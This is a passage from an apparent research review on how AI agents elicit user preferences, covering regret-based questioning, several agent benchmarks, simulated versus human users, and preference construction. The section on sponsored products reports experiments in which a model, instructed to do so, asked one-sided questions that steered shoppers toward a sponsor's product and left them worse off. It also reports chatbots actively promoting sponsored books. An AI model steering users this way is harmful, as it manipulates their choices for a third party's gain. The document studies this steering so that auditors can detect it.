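With detailed feedback, conversation added 54 points for vague speakers. When the tool answered only yes or no, they lost nearly half of that gain, while precise speakers lost hardly any of theirs.

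Even a yes-or-no answer helps, because it tells the user when to stop. All 284 successful conversations ended when the tool announced that the timetable was the best possible. The researchers ran no conversations without the tool, so we don't know how many of these users would have settled for a worse timetable. Scoring by the best timetable produced at any point also favours conversations over single exchanges, which usually produce only one.

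The benefit of conversation is unlikely to come only from the tool, because the tool can't propose a timetable and users still had to explain in ordinary language what was wrong with each one. A real parent can also look at a timetable and say whether it suits the family. But the parent can't see whether a better one exists, so even the 44.0% for vague speakers with yes-or-no feedback is probably too high for real conversations.

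The Ortega parent was told that the maximum utility was 0.748 and that it could not end the conversation below that. Without that number, a parent who had asked for an early start might well have accepted the 7:50 timetable, which has 78% of the best timetable's utility. Qin and colleagues' simulated travellers were at the opposite extreme, because they could never object to a high price. Most real users probably fall somewhere between the two.

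## Do agents ask the questions that change the decision?

Real parents, unlike simulated ones, tire of answering questions, so an agent has to decide which questions are worth the user's time. A question is worth asking only if some possible answer would change the agent's choice.

### What an answer is worth

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a formula that goes back to decision theorists in the 1960s:

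value of a question = average utility of the best choice after the answer − utility of the best choice now

The agent should ask if this value is greater than the cost of answering, and otherwise it should act.

In the previous section's example, hotel C is cheap and basic, hotel D is comfortable and expensive, and the user's weight on price is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3.

| Weight on price | Utility of C | Utility of D | Better hotel |
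|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.58 | C |
| 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.78 | D |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.68 | D |

Without asking, the agent recommends D, for an expected utility of 0.68. If it asks how much price matters and gets a reliable answer, it can recommend C to the first kind of user and D to the second, for an average utility of 0.75. The question is therefore worth 0.07.

Now suppose C costs as much as D but is still basic. D is then better for both kinds of user, so the question is worth nothing. The agent would learn just as much about the user from the answer, but it would recommend D either way.

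An answer can also matter because it changes what the agent is allowed to do, and *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes this possibility in its version of the calculation. For example, an agent that already knows which room the user would like may still need permission to spend the money.

### The regret of a missing fact

The formula needs a probability for each answer, and an agent often can't estimate these probabilities well. A more cautious method considers the worst case instead. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes a system that can keep asking about a user's preferences until the largest loss its recommendation could cause is acceptably small.

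*From Questions to Decisions* applies the same idea to single facts. A plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is its extra cost as a share of the lowest possible cost, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of a missing fact is the loss of the safest plan the agent could make without knowing whether the fact is true:

regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of the larger of (loss if the fact is true, loss if it is false)

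Suppose a dispatcher can choose among three delivery plans for two vans:

| Plan | Cost | Van 1 returns | Van 2 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 11:00 | 9:30 |
| B | $120 | 9:45 | 9:45 |
| C | $130 | 9:30 | 11:00 |

The agent doesn't know whether van 1 has to be back by 10:00. Plan A is the cheapest unless the van has to be back by then, which would make A impossible and B the cheapest.

| Plan | Loss with no deadline | Loss with the deadline | Larger loss |
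|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

Plan B is the safest choice when the agent doesn't know whether van 1 has a 10:00 deadline, so the regret of not knowing is 0.20. If the possible deadline applies to van 2 instead, plan A is the cheapest whether or not the deadline is real, and the regret is zero. The two facts differ only in the van number, but the agent gains from asking only about van 1.

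A fact can affect the user's profit without being worth asking about. In one of the study's tasks, the agent has to find the most profitable blend of sweets, and its records contain out-of-date ingredient prices. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent loses nothing by not knowing it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and not knowing it leads to a regret of 0.093.

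The regret also depends on what else the agent knows. In a shared-ride task, a rule that no passenger may travel for more than 25 minutes has a regret of zero for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for one that also knows all the other missing facts.

### Planning with facts that only one person knows

Ask2Decide (November 2026) tests agents on 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and rostering nurses. The agent receives a short request and a set of records that are incomplete or out of date. An "operator", played by a person or a language model, has the missing facts, such as that a truck has broken down or a nurse's certificate has lapsed.

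A solver calculated the regret of the 235 hidden facts, exactly in most cases and within bounds in the rest. Of these, 131 are relevant, meaning they affect which plan is best. Another 95 are "twins", which have the same form as a relevant fact but are about something else, like the deadline for van 2. They sound equally important but don't change the best plan.

The operator answers only specific questions, so asking "Are there any other constraints?" reveals nothing. The agent can ask questions, write a mathematical model and run a solver before it submits a plan. It is told that its first plan counts. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent can revise it up to twice, but revisions are scored separately.

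Each model also attempted every task with all the facts supplied at the start:

| Model | First-plan loss, all facts given | First-plan loss, had to ask | Questions per task | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.03 | 0.60 | 8.2 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.06 | 0.80 | 3.9 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.26 | 0.82 | 5.9 | 43% | 38% |
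| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol could solve nearly all the problems when it knew the facts, so most of its loss came from failing to learn them. The three models that regularly asked questions learned relevant facts only 5 to 11 percentage points more often than those facts' twins. This gap disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

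Each model attempted each task only once in each condition, so the small differences are uncertain. The comparison with twins is slightly unfair to the agents, because the solver uses the true fact, which the agent doesn't know when it asks. For example, asking when van 2 has to be back is pointless if the answer is 10:00, but an answer of 9:00 would have ruled out plan A. An agent can still improve its chances by looking at its draft plan. In plan A, van 1 returns later than van 2, so an early deadline is more likely to affect van 1. A good agent should therefore favour relevant facts, though it could not avoid every twin.

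These results are only indirect evidence about preferences. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was impossible to carry out in 58% of the tasks, and these failures account for about 0.58 of its average loss of 0.60. Plans that were feasible but too expensive added very little to the loss. Only 9% of the hidden facts change the objective, and none of those are in the 19 larger tasks.

The agent also tends to discover a missing constraint, because the operator can reject a plan that breaks it. After revisions, GPT-6.1 Sol's loss fell to 0.42, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 0.98 to 0.62, although it had asked almost nothing. But a missing preference might never prompt such a rejection, as with the overpriced trips in *COMPASS*.

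### Whether to ask and what to ask

Some agents fail because they don't ask at all. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) tests whether agents ask, using three versions of each request for a book from a catalogue of 20,000. In the first, the user states every requirement at the start. In the second, the user states one and gives the others when asked. In the third, the user has at least one requirement they never state, but they accept or reject each book the agent proposes.

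GPT-6.1 Sol found a suitable book at least 99% of the time when the user stated everything. When it had to ask, it succeeded 42% of the time with one search tool and 46% with another. In 40% to 49% of these conversations, it learned none of the facts it could have asked for. Whenever it learned all of them, it found a suitable book.

A short instruction mostly fixed this. The researchers told the agents that the user might have unstated requirements and that they should ask about them before recommending a book. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose by 59 percentage points, and all four models succeeded at least 93% of the time. However, one broad question can reveal every available fact in this test. Ask2Decide doesn't allow such questions, and agents there can ask many questions without finding the right ones. An instruction to ask may therefore help less when the agent also has to work out what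 to ask.

The third version was much harder, and the models' average success rate was 28%. In 78% of the failures where a suitable book existed, the agent recommended a book without first proposing it to the user. A simple program that used each rejection to rule out possible requirements succeeded in 43 of 45 such tasks. On a smaller set of tasks, the models had success rates of 71% to 83% with instructions to propose books first and an explanation of what a rejection or a refusal to answer meant.

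All of these requirements are strict filters, such as language or year of publication, so the results don't show whether agents would ask about taste. But people do leave a lot unsaid. Narasimhan and Narasimhan cite 11,348 conversations in which people recommended films to each other. The people looking for a film volunteered only 36% of their first requirements for genre, era or origin. They gave 52% when asked, and 12% only after a suggestion.

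### When asking has a price

An agent that asks about everything would do well on a test that ignores the user's time. RegretBench, which Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduced in July, charges for the conversation:

reward = 1 if the agent identifies what the user meant, or 0 if not − cost of the agent's words − penalties

The penalties apply to questions that don't help separate the possible meanings, questions asked after the meaning is clear, and some unhelpful replies from the user. Regret is the difference between the agent's reward and that of a planning program that knows the possible meanings but not which one is right. A rescaled version of regret is 0 for an agent that matches this program and 1 for an agent that answers immediately without asking.

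These are some of the results for ambiguous factual questions:

| Model | Identified the meaning | Average questions | Reward | Rescaled regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout identified the meaning about as often as GPT-4.1 but asked nearly twice as many questions, so its conversations were worth little more than an immediate answer.

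In product searches, where a request could match several products, the models asked between two and three questions on average. Rescaled regret was 0.99 for Llama 4 Maverick, 1.07 for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 2.01 for Grok 4.1 Fast. Overall, asking had a negligible benefit for Llama 4 Maverick and did at least as much harm as good for the other two.

The result depends heavily on how the test penalises length. It counts the agent's words but not the user's, so a short question that requires a long answer incurs little penalty. K2-Think V2's penalty per question was about 11 times Llama 4 Scout's, which suggests that its very poor score came mainly from producing too much text. A user might not mind that text if most of it were hidden reasoning.

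Qwen 3.5 Flash also asked more questions and earned less reward when users were less helpful. Its reward fell from 0.57 with cooperative users to 0.43 with vague ones and 0.40 with users who contradicted themselves, while its average number of questions rose from 1.1 to 2.3.

An agent can also use the value formula directly. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate the probability of each possible answer, calculate the value of each question and ask only if that value exceeded a set penalty for asking. In 18 of 20 comparisons, this did at least as well as the best of several simpler rules, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model's confidence was high.

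The two exceptions came when the penalty for asking questions was high. In one set of guessing games, the method scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, compared with 3.65 for the best simpler rule. With a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, so it would have done better by asking nothing and scoring zero. The method relies on the model's own probability estimates, and an agent that overestimates what it will learn will keep asking for too long. The researchers supplied the possible questions, so these tests show more about whether an agent can judge when to ask than whether it can think of a good question.

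### Preferences that users only hint at

Users may not directly answer a question about their preferences. In *UserBench*, a set of travel-planning tasks by Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), the simulated traveller starts with a vague request and only hints at preferences. For example, a traveller who wants a direct flight might mention having a tightly packed schedule. The traveller gives a hint when the agent asks about the right topic, or when the conversation has gone several turns without progress.

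For each part of the trip, such as the flight or hotel, some options satisfy all the preferences and one of these is the best value. The table shows how often the strongest models chose an acceptable option and how often they chose the best one:

| Model | Preferences uncovered by asking | Acceptable option | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26.3% | 31.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.1% | 36.1% | 20.4% |
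| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.9% | 32.8% | 24.5% |

Of the three models, GPT-4o chose an acceptable option most often but the best one least often. The difference between these two rates, the feasible-optimal gap, is about 16 percentage points for GPT-4o and 6 for Claude Sonnet 4. But a much bigger problem was that all three usually failed to find even an acceptable option, having uncovered only about a quarter of the user's preferences.

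When GPT-4o could recommend several options at once, its rate of acceptable options rose to 72.5%, even though it uncovered only 13.1% of the preferences by asking. It seems to have guessed instead of asking questions. Giving the models more turns didn't reliably help, because the extra conversation was often repetitive or off topic.

These models are now old, and nobody seems to have tested current ones on the same tasks, so the 2025 figures probably understate what agents can now do with a hint. However, GPT-6.1 Sol's results on other tests show that asking is still a problem.

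### Do simulated users mislead?

In nearly all the results so far, a language model or a program played the user. *From Questions to Decisions* tested how people answer, with 19 participants playing the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 tasks and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. Participants could see the hidden facts and whether each plan worked, and they could ask for hints about which question to answer.

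When people rejected a wrong plan, they left out the fact needed to correct it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for a language model with ordinary instructions. The model therefore gave the agent far more help in fixing its mistakes than a person would.

The researchers used these sessions to build a more realistic simulator. For each reply, a program first chooses a type of behaviour, such as rejecting the plan or giving a hint, at rates based on the participants' replies. A language model then selects the facts to reveal, and a second call to the model writes a reply of suitable length.

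| | People | Default simulator | Calibrated simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24 | 35 | 25 |
| Facts disclosed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Withheld the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plan optimal | 81.5% | 83.3% | 77.3% |
| Final-plan loss | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

The calibrated simulator answered more like a person, but about half the human replies in this comparison came from participants whose behaviour had shaped the simulator, so the resemblance might be weaker with new people. About 1% of the simulator's answers were wrong or invented.

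The agent's first plan was infeasible more often with the default simulator (48.5% of runs) than with people (32.9% of sessions). After revisions, the rates fell to 6.1% with the simulator and 7.6% with people. The simulator disclosed slightly fewer facts per reply, which may have made the first plans worse, but its detailed corrections probably improved the later ones.

Switching from the default simulator to the calibrated one also improved some scores and worsened others. On 24 smaller tasks, infeasible first plans rose from 14 to 16, and optimal final plans rose from 17 to 20. The average final loss still rose, from 0.136 to 0.167, because one more final plan was infeasible. When the agent received all the facts at the start, at most two first plans were infeasible with either simulator, so missing information matters regardless of which one is used.

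Studies of customer-service agents have also found differences between people and simulators. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people act as customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The same GPT-5.2 agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

The simulated customers were more polite than the human ones and supplied more details at once. A person might ask for help with a return and wait, while a simulator would give a name, email address and order number in its first message. An agent that rarely asks questions could do well with that simulator but badly with that person. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, and in a small trial, telling the simulators to behave more like the human customers made the overall match worse.

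*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o's success with simulated customers and with people in the United States. Simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. On tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time. Some of this may be chance, since five failures don't prove that a task is impossible, but because the errors run in both directions, no fixed percentage can correct a simulated score.

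Changing only the model that simulated the customer moved GPT-4o's success rate on the shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. With human customers, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a difference that an average across users would hide.

In all three studies, participants took their needs from written instructions, so the results show how people communicate facts they already have, but not how well they can answer questions about their own preferences.

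In *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) searched for difficult simulated users. Their system, StressSim (October 2026), keeps the user's goal fixed and varies how the user pursues it. It tries up to 20 conversations for each task and keeps the tactics that cause the most failures. It penalises conversations in which the user behaves implausibly or never supplies the necessary information. One common tactic is to withhold a fact until late in the conversation.

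On τ-bench's shop tasks, these users made agents much less reliable:

| Agent | User | Succeeded in one attempt | Succeeded in all of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Standard | 58.8% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Adversarial | 38.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 48.0% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Adversarial | 33.2% | 11.2% |

Two people checked a sample of 100 conversations and mostly agreed with the automatic judge about which were valid. They agreed with it less about whether the user had supplied all the necessary information, and the judge tended to be stricter on this. The agents ran with low reasoning effort, so they might do better at higher settings.

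Because the search looks for the most difficult plausible user, the lower scores don't predict how agents would do with typical customers. The tactics that work also differ between models. Tactics developed against two smaller models had no measurable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a fixed set of difficult users could miss the weaknesses of a new agent.

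## What if the user does not yet know what they want?

The instructions in those experiments told the people playing users what to want, but many real users don't yet know what they want. The Death Valley hiker wants the lowest price, but someone choosing a first car may not have decided how much safety or luggage space matters, and may never have thought about some of the features they will care about later.

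Research on choice suggests that people often form their preferences while they are choosing, a process psychologists call preference construction. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, argue that people can process only limited information, so they often lack well-defined preferences and build them with whatever strategy suits the task. This is an objection to the whole approach of learning and maximising a utility function, because such a function seems to describe preferences that exist before the conversation, so that the agent only has to discover them.

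### The answer can depend on the question

Some of the best evidence comes from people who contradict themselves when the question changes. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, describes an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, in which players considered pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips | +9 chips |
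| Riskier | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips | +9 chips |

When players had to choose between the two bets, about half took each. When they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the riskier one, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. A utility function that ranks the safer bet first can't also explain those prices.

Slovic's explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the amounts of money, while a choice draws attention to the chances of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to explain the result away by testing 13 possible flaws in the experiments, but the contradictions remained. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets where people played repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

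The same thing happens without gambling. In one study, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Others saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally good. Their answers implied that only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives.

Asking a user how much a sea view is worth may therefore give an agent a different weight for the view than showing the user two rooms and asking which is better. GUIDE, the system that interviewed simulated investors, combined choices between portfolios with statements about which features mattered more. Combining them works only if both kinds of answer reflect the same weights. The simulated investors had fixed weights, so the test could not reveal a mismatch.

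Slovic applies the idea that people construct their preferences as they choose to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as jobs, homes and medical treatments. This idea is a much weaker objection to a test in which the user simply wants the cheapest room.

### What an informed user would choose

A utility function can still be useful if it describes what the user would choose with better information. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it is the best treatment. Medicine A would cure him, while B would do almost nothing. Ron actually prefers B, but his informed preference is for A, which he would choose if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi argues that a utility function used to judge a person's welfare should be based on informed preferences.

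On this view, a user who has never heard of a feature can still have a utility function that includes it, so part of the agent's job is to supply the information the user lacks. Harsanyi acknowledges that nobody can observe informed preferences directly, since they are what a person would want under hypothetical conditions.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) objects to a broader version of this idea, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. The paper argues that this approach assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an ordinary human mind. The casino players, for example, already knew every probability and payoff, so it is hard to name a missing fact that would show them whether their choice or their price was the mistake.

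Users who do not yet know what they want may still have stable preferences. Simonson (2007), in *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?*, accepts that context affects choices but argues that much of the evidence that people construct preferences as they choose only shows how hard they find it to judge a feature in isolation. A shopper may not know whether a medium pillow will suit them until they have slept on it for a night. Simonson expects stable preferences to matter most when people experience the product itself.

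A reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), points out that preferences can be constructed and still be stable, and that context can affect people's experience of an option as well as their prediction of it. Three laboratory experiments in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* support the second point. Viewers rated television programmes, and the ratings a recommender system had shown them significantly influenced their own. In two of the experiments, viewers gave their ratings immediately after watching.

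The informed-user defence therefore works best when the user lacks facts, as Ron does, and less well when the way an agent presents the options changes what the user likes.

### Asking, showing and explaining

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, June 2026) applied these ideas to shopping agents. Its example is a new hiker buying boots, who may not realise that some boots run narrow or that tread depth affects which terrain is safe. Asking this hiker about tread depth is useless until the agent has explained why it matters.

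They divide a product's features into three kinds, with names borrowed from economics:

| Kind of feature | Example | What helps the user form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Price or size | A question |
| Experience | Whether a film builds tension slowly | Examples |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | An explanation |

To check whether people need all three kinds of help, Saracay and colleagues had 25 people imagine buying a sweater. Each person answered questions about the same ten features, such as price, neckline and material. They could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation.

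All 25 participants asked for help with at least one feature. Eleven asked for both examples and explanations, and 14 asked for only one. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after reading an explanation. They differed in which features they needed help with, and gender was the only feature that everyone classified the same way.

The participants were mostly young people recruited by word of mouth. The form listed examples and explanations as options, which may have encouraged people to ask for them. Saracay and colleagues counted any written preference as a success, so the study doesn't show whether the preferences lasted or led to sweaters that people liked.

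The best kind of help may also change during a conversation. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), 328 people chose between possible replies from a recommendation system, some of which asked about features while others showed items. Most people chose the questions about features early in the conversation, but this pattern changed later. The replies people preferred do not necessarily lead to better decisions.

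### Shoppers who learn as they talk

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test with 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is based on a real person's records, and the target is the last item the person bought or rated highly.

A clothes shopper starts with preferences on about 4 of the 37 features that matter, and a film shopper on about 2 of 88. The shopper forms a preference on another feature only when the agent mentions it in a suitable way. For example, if a shopper needs a fabric explained, asking about it has no effect.

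The agent has up to five turns, in which it can ask 20 questions and show ten items. It then searches the catalogue more thoroughly and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences formed so far, and the agent succeeds if that item is the target. The agent can therefore fail by leaving out the target, or by including it without giving the shopper enough knowledge to recognise it.

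Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target in 94.3% of cases when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start. After a conversation, the success rate was only 27.6%. The other models also did poorly:

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 19% |
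| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 16% |

No model exceeded 56% for any kind of product. Preference construction accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy, because agents also do worse when they have to ask for preferences the shopper already has. GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time when shoppers could answer any question, and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations.

GPT-4.1 mini, one of the weaker models, did best on average. It typically used all five turns and showed more examples than the others. GPT-5.2 usually stopped after two or three turns and searched the catalogue much more, but the extra searching couldn't compensate for shoppers not yet knowing what they wanted. A fifth of its questions were requests to confirm something shoppers had already said clearly.

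None of the models offered technical explanations unprompted, even though their instructions summarised the three kinds of feature. But this can't be the main reason for the low scores. Only about a quarter of the clothing features and a tenth of the film features needed an explanation, so an agent that explained nothing could still have helped shoppers form about 75% of their preferences for clothes and 90% for films, compared with the best results of 54% and 40%.

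Poor use of examples seems to have mattered more. When agents showed an item, they tended to repeat the features the shopper had already mentioned instead of pointing out new ones. Saracay and colleagues replaced these descriptions with complete lists of each item's features. With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, the share of preferences that shoppers formed rose from 44% to 61%, and the agent's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. A real shopper would probably stop reading a list of dozens of features, though, whereas a simulated shopper can learn from all of them.

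Giving the agents a shopper's earlier purchases or ratings did not help. With this history, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rate was only 24%.

In CoShop, a program sorts each shopper's features into the three kinds by comparing their past choices with the whole catalogue. This has the odd result that all 100 book shoppers need an explanation before they can have a preference about the author. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, plays the shopper and works out which features the agent's messages refer to. In a check, it interpreted questions correctly only 74% of the time.

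The test also fixes each shopper's target before the conversation starts. The shopper gradually becomes aware of preferences that match this target, much as Ron would come to prefer medicine A. The conversation can't change these preferences, so CoShop can't measure whether an agent has influenced what someone wants.

### A question that favours a sponsor

An agent that helps a user form preferences can also steer those preferences. Slovic discusses a similar concern in medicine, raised by the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor helps create those preferences and has to avoid dominating the patient. A shopping agent may also have a conflict of interest, because the company that runs it may earn more from some products than from others.

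In September 2026 Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested whether an agent could favour a sponsor just by choosing what to ask. One of the examples has two pairs of headphones, scored from 0 to 10:

| | Headphones A | Headphones B |
|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 4 | 10 |
| Battery life | 6 | 6 |
| A third feature | 9 | 4 |
| Price | 103 | 114 |

Suppose an agent asks two shoppers, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The first shopper puts a weight of 0.22 on comfort, 0.10 on battery life and 0.68 on a third feature. The second puts 0.68 on comfort, 0.10 on battery life and 0.22 on the third feature. Both truthfully answer "comfort", so the agent recommends option B to both.

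The utility of each pair is the weighted average of its scores, divided by 10, minus a small penalty for the higher price:

| Shopper | Utility of A | Utility of B | Regret from buying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about the third feature | 0.760 | 0.525 | 0.235 |
| Cares most about comfort | 0.530 | 0.801 | 0 |

B is a good choice for only one of the shoppers. Recommending it is still reasonable, because comfort is the only useful thing the recommender has learned about. If every combination of weights was equally likely beforehand, B has an expected utility of 0.71 after the answer, compared with 0.60 for A. Asking the shoppers to compare comfort with the third feature would have told them apart.

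In the main experiment, GPT-6 Sol wrote the questions for 40 cases involving chairs, vacuum cleaners, laptops and tents. These were 20 combinations of products and preferences, each used twice so that both products took a turn as the sponsor's. A program answered honestly for the shopper. GPT-6 Sol then made the recommendation too, but in a fresh session with no information about which product had a sponsor. It wrote the questions under three different instructions:

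| Instruction for writing the question | Sponsored product chosen |
|---|---|
| Ask about a useful trade-off | 40% |
| The platform benefits from the sponsored product, but remain helpful | 40% |
| Ask about the sponsor's strength and leave out the rival's | 70% |

The deliberately one-sided questions left the shopper worse off than neutral questions did in 12 of the 40 cases and better off in none. They lowered utility by an average of 0.0547 (95% interval 0.0291 to 0.0828) across all cases, and by about 0.18 across the 12 harmed cases. A program that used Bayes' rule to make the recommendations gave almost the same result, so better reasoning by the recommender would not have solved the problem.

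Merely telling GPT-6 Sol about the platform's interest made no difference. It still asked about both products' strengths in 39 of the 40 cases. The experiment therefore shows that steering through questions can work, but not that agents do it without being told to or that any shop tells them to.

All the products follow almost the same pattern, with one strength each and a tie on the third feature, and each shopper answers only one question. Li also invented the preferences and the utility formula, so the loss of 0.0547 doesn't measure how much a real customer would lose.

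This kind of steering would be hard to notice from the recommendation alone. A language-model judge rated the recommendations in 20 of the one-sided conversations as consistent with the shopper's answer, although five had a regret above 0.05. It also flagged all 20 questions for leaving out an important trade-off. An auditor would therefore need to check the agent's questions as well as its recommendations.

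Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested more direct forms of influence on people in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Participants chose an e-book from a selection in which one in five, picked at random, was sponsored. They chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with a search page and 26.8% with a chatbot that simply listed sponsored books first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share rose substantially when the chatbot actively promoted the sponsored books.

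Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar instead. Those the chatbot had tried to persuade were not significantly less willing to keep their books. The sponsored books may have been just as good, or the chatbot may have created a real preference for them, but we can't tell which from the choice between a book and a dollar.

### Would the user be better off?

A recommendation can follow the user's answers and still leave them worse off, so some researchers want agents to check its effect on the user directly. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) proposes two such tests for recommending places to go. Both use net utility, which is the enjoyment of an activity minus the time and money spent getting there.

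The no-harm test allows a recommendation only if:

probability that its net utility is at least zero ≥ a chosen threshold

The regret test allows it only if:

expected regret ≤ a chosen limit

If nothing passes, the system recommends nothing and the user chooses alone.

Suppose a user would gain 0.90 in enjoyment from a restaurant across town but lose 0.85 to travel, while a nearby café would give them 0.60 in enjoyment and lose them 0.40 to travel. The net utility is 0.05 for the restaurant and 0.20 for the café, so the café is the better choice, although a system that ranked places by enjoyment alone would recommend the restaurant. If the error in these net estimates is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the restaurant has a 54% chance of being worth the trip and the café has a 66% chance, so only the café passes a 60% threshold.

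Uğurel and Yabe simulated 250 people in an invented city for 60 days. The system learned from their reactions for 59 days, and the researchers measured the results on the last:

| Recommendation policy | Average net utility | Trips not worth making | No recommendation given | Worse off than choosing alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% | 100% | – |
| Standard | 0.089 | 36.7% | 33.2% | 39.7% |
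| No-harm test, 60% threshold | 0.231 | 24.8% | 62.0% | 32.2% |
| Regret test | 0.242 | 22.8% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of preferences | 0.377 | 17.6% | 40.9% | 27.8% |

The tests more than doubled the standard system's average net utility, partly by making it recommend less often. But when the tests were too strict, people went back to choosing poorly for themselves. Even with the tests, almost a third of people who followed a recommendation would have done better alone. The people, their preferences and the city are simulated, so the size of the benefit for real travellers is unknown.

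Uğurel and Yabe describe the regret test as a comparison with the best option the user would have found alone, but their formula uses the best option available. If the Death Valley hiker would have booked a $1,250 room without help, recommending one for $1,200 saves $50. But the $1,200 room still costs $137.40 more than the cheapest, so a strict limit on regret under the formula would reject it. Comparing with the user's own choice fits the aim of not making anyone worse off, but the agent then has to predict what the user would have chosen.

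The headphones example shows why an agent might need both tests. In Li's scoring, buying nothing has a utility of 0.24. Headphones B have a utility of 0.525 for the shopper who cares most about the third feature, so recommending them passes a no-harm test. It fails a regret test with a limit of 0.05, because A would have been better by 0.235. However, the recommender can't calculate that regret without knowing the weight that the question didn't elicit.

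Li tried a more cautious version that assumes the worst about anything the shopper has not said. After the answer "comfort", the shopper might still care only about the third feature, in which case B would have a regret of 0.53. The program therefore asks a neutral question before recommending anything. It could approve a recommendation immediately in 34 of the 40 cases after a neutral question, but in only 16 after a one-sided question. The extra question reduced the average regret to 0.0008, the same as starting with a neutral question.

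All these checks take the user's preferences as given. If an agent persuades the hiker that a spa is essential, an expensive hotel with a spa may pass both welfare tests, because the agent will judge the hotel by the preference it has just created. Using the hiker's preferences from before the conversation would avoid this, but would also ignore anything useful the hiker had learned, such as how hot Death Valley gets in August.
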